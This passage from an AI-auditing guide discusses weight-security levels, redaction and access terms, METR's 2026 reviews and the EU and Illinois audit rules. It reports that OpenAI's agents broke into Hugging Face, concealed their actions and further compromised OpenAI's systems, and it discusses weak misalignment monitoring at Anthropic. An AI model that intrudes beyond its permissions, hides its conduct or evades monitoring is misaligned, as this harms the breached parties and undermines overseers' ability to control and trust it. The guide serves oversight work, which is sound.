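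The most common mistake with security certificates is overlooking their scope, which may include the vendor's offices and customer database but leave out the servers on which it trains models. Under the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines, auditors should obtain any SOC 2 Type II or ISO reports and confirm that they cover training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. SOC 2 reports can also exclude the controls of suppliers such as the cloud host, in which case the auditor needs the supplier's report as well.

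A Type II report on the year to March can't cover a model that went into service in June. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* recommends a new assessment every year and after significant changes. If a vendor says it follows the AI Controls Matrix, the auditor should ask who checked this, because a company can fill in a list of controls about itself without any outside assessment.

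### RAND's security levels for model weights

Ordinary security certificates don't show which attackers a company could keep out. RAND tried to fill this gap for frontier models in a 2024 study. Drawing on interviews with security and AI experts, it identified 38 ways to steal model weights and defined five security levels (SLs). Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it would probably stop | Examples of measures and tests |
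|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption of weights where practical, multifactor login, internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, rewards for reporting flaws |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Weights reachable only through restricted software, advanced red-teaming, two independent layers of security |
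| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, staged attempts to extract weights, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network except in production use, a constant search for unknown flaws, eight independent layers |

RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024 and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes the SL5 Task Force's efforts to make this level a standard that AI companies can adopt.

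RAND describes its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so an auditor shouldn't treat the levels as grades that a company can pass. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but not on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. An auditor can therefore be much more confident that a company has taken the SL4 measures than that those measures would stop a foreign intelligence agency.

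The levels also apply only to theft of the weights. RAND left out data poisoning and most prompt injection, so a company at SL4 could still sell an agent that obeys instructions in hidden text. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), created a parallel scale for the techniques that developers use to build better models. These are harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its techniques, so a vendor that claims "level 3" should state what it is protecting.

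### Where frontier vendors stand

The available estimates put most frontier companies at or just below SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which covers events up to spring 2026, judges them broadly equivalent to SL3. It adds that Anthropic has taken at least one SL4 measure and also limits how fast data can leave its network, though not with the hardware enforcement that SL4 requires. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk, estimated that most companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but noted that nobody states this publicly.

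The lower estimate seems safer. SL2 measures include reviewing suppliers' security and monitoring how systems are configured, yet Anthropic's reported problems in spring 2026 included the contractor breach and a misconfigured website system that revealed Mythos Preview early. The company also accidentally exposed the source code of its coding product. None of these incidents reportedly involved theft of weights, so they don't prove that Anthropic falls short of SL3 for the weights. But they are a good reason for an auditor to check the basic measures before asking about the advanced ones.

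Company policies are weaker evidence. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found commitments to securing model weights in 11 companies' policies, but a commitment doesn't show that the measures are in place. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) records that Anthropic deployed Claude Sonnet 4.5 under "ASL-3", the company's own standard, not RAND's similarly named SL3.

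These levels are irrelevant to models with openly released weights, including most of the known frontier models from China, because nobody needs to steal weights that anyone can download. An auditor would still need evidence about the supply chain and the running system.

### When the security file is a guide for attackers

A thief with a vendor's complete security file would know where the model weights are, which flaws remain unfixed and what monitoring misses. Vendors therefore have a stronger case for keeping this information secret than they do for most other information. The case gets stronger as security improves, since RAND's SL4 measures include treating details of the weight-protection system as sensitive. An auditor's computer can also become a target. RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data and outside firms that hold information among the ways to reach model weights.

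As with red-teaming records, parts of the file aren't sensitive, such as the date and scope of the last penetration test or the typical repair time. For the rest, the vendor and the auditor can combine three arrangements, each of which has a drawback for the auditor.

**Staged disclosure** starts with the least sensitive material. The hiring-tool vendor might first send its certificates and an index of every security document it holds. After signing a confidentiality agreement, the auditor would receive the full SOC 2 report, the component inventory and summaries of penetration tests. Details of an open flaw could wait until the vendor has repaired it, as long as the auditor learns immediately that it exists and how severe the vendor thinks it is.

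Disclosure in stages takes time, and the auditor may have to issue a conclusion before the last stage. The vendor also controls what the auditor knows to ask for. The index of documents helps, because the auditor can choose from it and notice when a document never arrives. If a severe flaw is still unfixed at the deadline, the audit report should say that the auditor relied on the vendor's rating of it.

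**Inspection without copies** lets the auditor read the most sensitive documents on the vendor's premises or on a locked-down computer. The auditor can see the original penetration-test report and watch an engineer look up who has access to the weights. But colleagues elsewhere can't check what the auditor read, and if the vendor later disputes a finding, the auditor has only notes as evidence. The vendor could agree to keep the documents unchanged for several years while the auditor keeps their hashes, which would expose any later substitution. The EU Code may also require a background check for access to unreleased weights, which can delay the work and reduce the number of available auditors.

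**Summary findings** reveal the least. A specialist both sides trust reads the full file and tells the auditor, for example, that no known flaw gives an outsider access to applicants' data. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarize or analyze material too sensitive to share directly. Either way, the auditor relies on the specialist's or the model's judgment of what matters. A summary can also hide a danger created by several small weaknesses together, such as a shared password, a missing alert and a forgotten copy of the database. Before relying on an AI summary, the auditor should test the method on a file with known weaknesses and see how many it reports.

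For the hiring tool, staged disclosure and a day or two of inspection should normally be enough. Summaries make more sense for the details of how a frontier developer protects its weights, because leaking them could help a hostile state. The auditor should still inspect a random sample of the underlying records directly and state in the report which conclusions rest only on summaries.

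## Confidential review, redaction and publication

Vendors have the clearest case for keeping their security files secret, but they also withhold training methods, customer records and test results. Whether it is fair to withhold material depends on who would receive it. A detail that a rival could exploit may be harmless if shared only with an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The auditor should therefore find out early whether the vendor objects to sharing the material with the auditor or only to publishing it.

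### Why vendors withhold material

Vendors most often object that the material is a trade secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about computing power and training as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive. A rival could use such details to skip expensive experiments. The hiring-tool vendor might want to hide which features of a CV its model weighs most heavily. Publishing this kind of information can harm vendors, though perhaps less than they fear, since some developers already disclose the computing power they use for training.

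Personal data raises a different problem because disclosure can harm job applicants rather than the vendor's owners. CVs contain names, addresses and work histories, and the vendor may need the employer's permission to share them. An auditor comparing how the tool treats men and women needs to know each applicant's sex, so the vendor can't remove all personal data. It is better for the vendor to keep that field, remove names and contact details, and leave the records on its own servers, because a work history alone can identify someone.

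Anthropic also says some safety information could help malicious actors. As with jailbreaks, this objection usually weakens once every affected product has a fix.

The newest worry is that auditors could take proprietary information to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared this of evaluators working inside their offices. The same evaluators often work with competitors. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise.

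Staff can leak confidential information by accident. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff about calendar entries that appear on screens outside meeting rooms, and about confirming that METR lacks access to something, because a listener can work out by elimination what it does have access to. Evaluators are also targets for attackers. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its keys for public models in March and used up a large amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but calls both incidents near-misses. These incidents are a good reason to demand better security from evaluators, but not to turn them away.

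A vendor that calls a passage a trade secret should be able to explain who could exploit it, how, and why a less exact version would be just as damaging. The hiring-tool vendor could probably meet this test for the text of its system prompt, but it could not meet it for the finding that the tool rejects women more often than men, because that finding reveals nothing about how the tool works.

Even when a vendor's objection is sincere, the resulting redactions can remove the most important evidence. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the AI companies told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

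### What each protection costs the audit

| Protection | What it prevents | How it weakens the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Auditors telling rivals or the press what they saw | The auditor may be unable to correct a misleading public claim or warn people about a danger |
| On-site review | Copies leaving the building | The work stops when the visit ends, and nobody else can repeat it |
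| Limits on notes | Somebody rebuilding secret text or code from an auditor's notebook | The auditor relies on memory and has little to show if the vendor disputes a finding |
| Secure computing environment | Bulk copying of data | The auditor may have only the vendor's tools, and the vendor can see what the auditor searches for |
| Small cleared team | Secrets spreading through the auditor's organization | Fewer specialists see the evidence, and colleagues can't check the reasoning |
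| Separate reports for the board, regulators and the public | Sensitive detail reaching people who don't need it | Readers of different versions may come away with different impressions |

The terms of the confidentiality agreement matter more than whether there is one. The agreement should let the auditor state that the audit took place, describe its scope, make any reports the law requires, and correct the record if the vendor misquotes the result. Without the right to correct the record, the hiring-tool vendor could advertise that it "passed an independent audit" of a product the auditor had criticized.

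Evaluators also restrict what they say publicly. METR tells its staff not to comment on AI companies based on private information. It also tells them to avoid blanket statements outside official communications, such as saying that no company is close to being able to do a certain task. This is prudent because a stray remark could reveal what an unreleased model can do, but it also means that some of the best-informed people outside the companies say little in public debate.

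METR's internal rules show how strictly a small cleared team can protect confidential information. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation can see its output. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to siloed within the organization, and logs lapses. It also holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, which doesn't test whether controls work in operation. A vendor could reasonably ask any auditor for a similar description of its confidentiality rules.

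Limits on notes are easier to accept if both sides agree on exceptions. The auditor of the hiring tool should be free to record version numbers, hashes, counts, dates and conclusions, none of which would let a reader rebuild the product. The vendor could check the notes for secrets before the auditor leaves, but should have no right to remove an opinion. For narrow claims, such as that the deployed model is the one that was tested, hardware attestation or a zero-knowledge proof may make limits on notes unnecessary, because the auditor never needs to see the secret.

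If different readers get separate reports, the auditor should write all of them and put the same conclusion in each. A vendor that writes the public report can leave out the auditor's doubts while keeping every fact accurate. For example, the hiring-tool vendor's board might learn which manager approved the release after a bad test, a regulator might get the full statistics, and the public might get the version of the tool and the size of the gap between men and women.

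### Three reviews by METR in 2026

Between August and November 2026, METR reviewed material from OpenAI once and from Anthropic twice, under noticeably different terms, and published the results in three reports. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) covers the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The two Anthropic reports are *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

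| | Hugging Face breach (August) | Anthropic's risk report (October) | Research acceleration at Anthropic (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Three investigators, six days on site | A "relatively lightweight" review | The equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks |
| What METR received | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries and conversations with nine researchers | The internal version of the risk report | Internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use; about 15 interviews; the private risk report |
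| Company's rights over the text | To redact anything non-public except the broad scope and terms | To redact any part or veto publication | To redact anything non-public |
| What the company removed | Most excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, and some figures | Nothing from the review | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

The amount of redaction is a poor measure of openness, because an auditor who has seen only one document has little confidential information to redact. METR had the least access in October, when Anthropic redacted nothing, and far more in November, when Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

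### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's report confirms the terms that earlier accounts described. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, agreed with OpenAI on July 29 to answer seven questions. These covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark had contributed.

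The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went, how the behavior arose in training, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also set the period covered, June 26 to July 13, which left out related behavior in training since May and the agents' further compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. METR could therefore conclude a good deal about what the agents did and why, but almost nothing about whether OpenAI had taken proper precautions. A reader who saw only the words "independent investigation" might easily assume it covered both.

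The evidence improved because METR complained about it. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR wrote in its drafts that this evidence had gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice. On the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. To test whether the set was complete, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

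Any auditor can use this check. For example, if the hiring-tool vendor hands over review records, the auditor can pick 100 rejection emails from the mail server and count how many have a matching record.

The visit also had the usual drawbacks of working on the vendor's premises. METR ran out of time to repeat some of its earlier experiments on the full dataset. The transcripts were so long that the team left much of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. METR reports that these agents made errors it didn't catch for some time, and it expects that others remain. METR doesn't suggest that the analysis was biased in OpenAI's favor, but an auditor who has to work in a vendor's environment should still negotiate for at least one analysis tool that the vendor didn't build.

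METR could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. That is a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but a vendor could agree to reactivate it briefly for a supervised test.

METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets so that readers could tell them from the agents' own words. OpenAI also had METR replace part of a name that one agent had chosen for itself. At the top of the report, METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes it.

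METR's wish to be invited back was a less visible influence. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from bringing in outside investigators affected its judgment calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its substantive claims. The admission is to METR's credit, but the brackets that mark redactions can't show readers which criticisms an auditor decided not to write.

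OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI said it had engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, and that METR's and Redwood's work had informed its analysis. But METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside the agreed scope. Readers therefore can't rely on METR's investigation to confirm OpenAI's account of why its safeguards failed.

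### Anthropic's risk report

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models had limited abilities rather than because its safeguards or alignment training were strong. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

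Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of the report. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They said so publicly without publishing the examples, but readers still can't tell how much weaker the monitoring is.

This is a strong argument for letting an auditor read both versions of a redacted document. METR had done so before. Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR could draw on five passages that Anthropic had removed from its public report.

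But the reviewers had only a document that Anthropic had written. They could see what Anthropic removed from the private version before publication, but they could not find examples missing from both versions. Their critical findings on monitoring are therefore more convincing than their favorable ones, because Anthropic had little reason to make its monitoring look worse than it was.

Anthropic also had the right to veto the review. Anthropic didn't use it, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's pre-publication check. A veto can still distort the public record, much as selective reporting of tests does, because readers see only the reviews the company allowed. Announcing each review before it starts would help readers notice if one is never published.

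### Research acceleration at Anthropic

METR's November assessment estimated how quickly Anthropic's models are improving and how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and took no payment apart from free use of its models. They concluded that the models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, and calls this judgment substantially uncertain.

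Readers can examine part of the case themselves. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on an index combining benchmark scores has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. From these figures alone, someone could argue that the pace of progress had risen by only 10% or that it had nearly tripled.

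Evidence from inside the company could narrow that range, but METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This objection concerns both trade secrets and safety, since faster rivals could be bad for Anthropic and for everyone else. Outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that the company was preparing to sell its shares to the public at the time. Neither motive would justify keeping the evidence from a regulator that could hold it securely.

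METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. Unlike a hash match, which one trusted person can confirm, ambiguous evidence needs other experts to argue over it, so it loses the most from confidential review.

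The assessment also shows that a public report can leave out information from the private version even when no figure is removed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the private and public versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and thought the true figure was probably lower, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

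The difference matters because a factor of two was linked to Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The public sentence may well have been true, so an auditor who had checked only whether it was true would have missed the problem.

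### The dispute over embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the vendor with access similar to an employee's, and so sees much more than the vendor would publish. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators. According to Reuters, he said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

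Evaluators responded with conditions. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes an open letter of September 18 from the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and an institute founded by Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. The letter asks for:

- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's internal assessors have
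- unhindered access to the board and other governing bodies
- freedom to publish results
- protection from retaliation
- several evaluators at each company, with different perspectives and specialties

Dozens of people signed the document, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The coalition's members hope to do this work, so they benefit from generous terms. Access to the board still seems especially valuable, because otherwise an evaluator may have to report a problem to the manager who caused it.

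The private negotiations were harder than the public statements suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to these sources, both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8.

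Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its work, and that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications. It keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

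The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check their account, but the replies confirm that Anthropic approves some reports and that OpenAI redacts. Anthropic's exception for new firms is hard to reconcile with "without editorial control". Inexperience is a better reason to correct a firm's factual errors than to require approval of its conclusions. Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, stating that the companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without consent. Those terms would be far more generous than those METR has reported.

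Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The November report is the best available test of the arrangement. METR published its main conclusions, including one that was awkward for Anthropic, but the public did not see most of the key evidence. Amodei's promise covered "key findings", so Anthropic arguably kept it, but a promise of editorial independence that doesn't mention evidence protects only the auditor's conclusions.

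Whether a verdict is enough depends on how settled the methods are. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control. An evaluator's conclusion therefore depends on difficult judgments, and other scientists need the evidence to form their own view. Publication also lets them judge the evaluator's work, which makes it harder for a company to hire a lenient one. Even the report on the Hugging Face case, where Cotra was one of the three investigators, described its methods but did not include the prompts or code that METR used.

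Cotra's argument is persuasive for frontier risks but weaker for ordinary products. If the question is whether the hiring tool invites men and women at similar rates, a competent auditor can state the method and the result, and readers lose little by not seeing the CVs. Cotra also wants companies to learn from each other's published evidence, which Anthropic's redactions were meant to prevent. This conflict is limited because Cotra's examples are alignment training and monitoring, and a company could describe how well its monitors work without revealing how it makes its models more capable.

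SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that embedding METR would achieve much on any terms. The post cites METR's small staff, its social ties to people at AI companies (which METR acknowledges) and its offices in a research center that also hosts some of those companies' employees. METR contradicted Anthropic's public wording in November, so the suspicion that it would simply endorse the company looks overstated. But SE Gyges is right that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. An evaluator in that position has to weigh each criticism against the risk of losing access, much as METR described in the OpenAI case.

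The measures the companies discussed to stop leaks could make this worse. Reuters reports that these measures included having employees observe embedded teams and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Staff are less likely to speak openly to an evaluator with a colleague listening, so observers should at least stay out of interviews. Barring individuals from working at two companies at once seems tolerable, but barring whole organizations would be a serious loss, because few are qualified and an evaluator that sees several companies can tell which has unusually weak safeguards.

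### Rules for redaction

The vendor and the auditor should agree on redaction rules before the work starts, when neither knows what the audit will find. The vendor may propose removals on stated grounds, such as a live security flaw, personal data or a specific trade secret. It should not be able to remove the scope, the terms of access, the conclusions or the fact that it made redactions. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI agreed at the outset only that METR could describe the broad scope and terms, so any conclusion based on non-public information could be redacted.

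The report should mark each redaction in the text and give the reason beside it. Readers learn almost nothing from a general note that "some confidential information has been removed". After METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, who works at METR, listed the redactions by type: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions. The list lets readers judge whether the redactions were reasonable, without revealing anything confidential.

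The vendor should also replace a sensitive detail with a less exact one wherever it can, instead of deleting it. For the hiring tool, that might mean:

| What the vendor wants to remove | What the public report can state instead |
|---|---|
| The wording of an attack that still works | The number of attempts and successes, the severity, and when the auditor will publish the wording |
| The name of the company that supplies the model | That another company supplies it, and whether the auditor saw that company's records |
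| Applicants' CVs | Totals for each group, with very small groups combined |
| The exact weights given to skills and experience | Whether any factor closely tracks sex, age or ethnicity |
| The name of the manager who approved the release | The manager's role, the date and what they knew |

The auditor, not the vendor, should then state whether the removed material matters to the conclusions and whether it is favorable or unfavorable to the vendor. Suppose the auditor of the hiring tool makes 20 findings, 12 favorable and 8 unfavorable. The vendor claims six of the unfavorable ones as trade secrets, and each claim is reasonable on its own. Readers of the public report see 12 favorable findings and 2 unfavorable ones, so the favorable share has risen from 60% to 86%. If the auditor adds that all six missing findings were unfavorable, readers can correct for most of the distortion without learning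 the secrets. Jurkovic and colleagues did much the same when they reported that the private examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker.

Sometimes even a description of the redacted material would reveal the secret. METR had this difficulty with some of Anthropic's redactions in November. In such cases, the auditor can state which conclusion depends on the missing material, say how confident they would be without it, and give the full version to the board and to a regulator if one has authority to receive it. If the vendor won't allow even that, the auditor should not issue a favorable conclusion on that point.

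Disagreements over redactions need a deadline and someone to settle them. For the hiring tool, the vendor might have ten working days to propose redactions, and a lawyer or specialist both sides chose in advance could read both versions and decide. If the vendor misses the deadline, the auditor publishes. Without a time limit, a vendor could delay a critical report until it has replaced the product, then dismiss the findings as out of date.

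Redactions should expire. The auditor can publish the wording of an attack once the vendor has fixed the flaw, and a computing power figure that would help a rival today may be of little use in two years. The agreement should specify who keeps the full report until the redactions expire. The auditor should at least keep a hash of it, so that it can detect any changes to the redacted passages when they are released.

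## Laws, contracts and pledges that require disclosure

Rules for redaction matter only once a vendor has agreed to an audit or a law requires one. Most laws on AI documentation give regulators, not independent auditors, the right to see a vendor's records. The main exception is an Illinois law that will require the largest frontier developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor of an ordinary product, such as the hiring tool, usually has to rely on a contract for access.

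### The EU AI Act

The provider of a high-risk system must write the technical documentation before selling the system and keep it for ten years afterwards (Articles 11 and 18). National authorities can demand the documentation if they give reasons. An auditor hired by an employer has no such right, so a hiring-tool vendor can refuse to share it.

For some systems, a notified body (an outside organization authorized by a government to assess products) must also examine the file. These are mainly certain biometric systems, and products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. Providers of hiring software assess their own compliance, so the file may go unread outside the company unless an authority asks for it.

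Under Article 74, authorities can see the documentation and the data used for training, validation and testing. They can demand source code only if they need it to judge compliance and tests and checks based on that material have proved insufficient. Notified bodies can examine the trained model and its parameters only as a last resort (Annex VII). Everyone who receives such material under the Act must protect trade secrets and source code (Article 78).

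The European Commission has broader powers over general-purpose models. It can request documents and other information from a developer (Article 91). If those are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model through an API or other technical means, including source code (Article 92). The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, though it chooses both the experts and the questions. Such an appointment is the clearest way for an outside assessor to gain a legal right of access under the Act.

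The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing a request for documents or access. The same limits apply to most breaches by providers of high-risk systems, except that small companies face the lower of the two amounts. If the hiring-tool vendor has a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine is €600,000.

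Vendors don't have to meet the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Until those dates, a vendor may not have written the Annex IV file that an auditor asks for.

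### Outside evaluators under the EU Code of Practice

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models commit to having qualified outside evaluators test their models for systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none.

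Signatories also commit to giving enough outside evaluators free access, after a model's release, to its most capable versions, its written reasoning and, where one exists, a version with few safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who publish findings responsibly. Without this protection, an evaluator who breaks a product's terms of use could face a lawsuit or a blocked account.

The evaluators' reports go to the EU's AI Office as part of the developer's report on the model, and the public may see only a summary. The Code covers tests of models rather than audits of companies, so it gives evaluators no right to read board minutes or check whether managers followed the release rules.

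Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. A signatory that breaks the Code cannot be fined for that alone. However, it loses an easy way to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, and the Commission can fine it for breaching those duties.

### The audit clause in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Public Act 104-0538, on July 7, 2026. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes it as the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. Similar laws in California and New York require developers to publish a safety framework but not to have it audited.

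A developer would go through the audit process in this order:

1. **Check whether the law applies.** It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, including later fine-tuning, and whose revenue, with affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.
2. **Hire an auditor.** The duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later, and recurs every year. The auditor must have shown competence and have access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.
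3. **Provide access.** The auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read material on its premises, sign a confidentiality agreement, and limit notes and copies.
4. **Receive the report.** It must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess internal controls in detail. It must also name the audit staff, disclose conflicts of interest, and describe the methods and the kind of information reviewed. The lead auditor signs it.
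5. **Publish it.** Within 30 days, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.
6. **Keep the original.** The developer must store the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years.

The audit checks whether the developer complies with one section of the Act, not whether its models are safe. That section requires a safety framework, transparency reports and regular reports to the state summarizing risks from internal use, and it bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, such as how the developer sets risk thresholds and secures unreleased weights, but the Act sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer could promise very little testing, do exactly what it promised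 and get a clean report.

Another section of the Act sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. An auditor would check how the developer's framework handles incidents, but the clause doesn't expressly require the auditor to check whether each report reached the state within 72 hours. This gap is significant because Anthropic and OpenAI took a long time to notice and report some of their incidents in 2026.

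The access clause is also ambiguous, because it covers "materials" but doesn't mention running the model or interviewing staff. An auditor could reasonably claim that checking a reported test result requires rerunning part of the test, but the Act has no procedure for settling the dispute if the developer disagrees. The Act requires the report to describe what the auditor reviewed. A careful auditor should also list what the developer refused to provide, although the Act doesn't require it.

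Even the state may not get the full report. The Act gives the agency and the attorney general access on request to a version "with redactions" made by the developer. Redactions must be necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, and the developer must describe and justify each one as far as those concerns allow. The Illinois General Assembly exempted unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so it evidently expected officials to obtain some, but the audit clause gives them no clear right to do so.

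The fine for failing to have an audit is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can sue. For a company with over $500 million in revenue, the first fine is no more than the price of a moderately thorough audit, according to Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

### Rules for auditors in California and Virginia

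In September 2026, California passed two laws that regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. The first, SB 813, gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, calls it a "first-in-the-nation framework". Under the law's text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), no developer or deployer has to undergo an audit.

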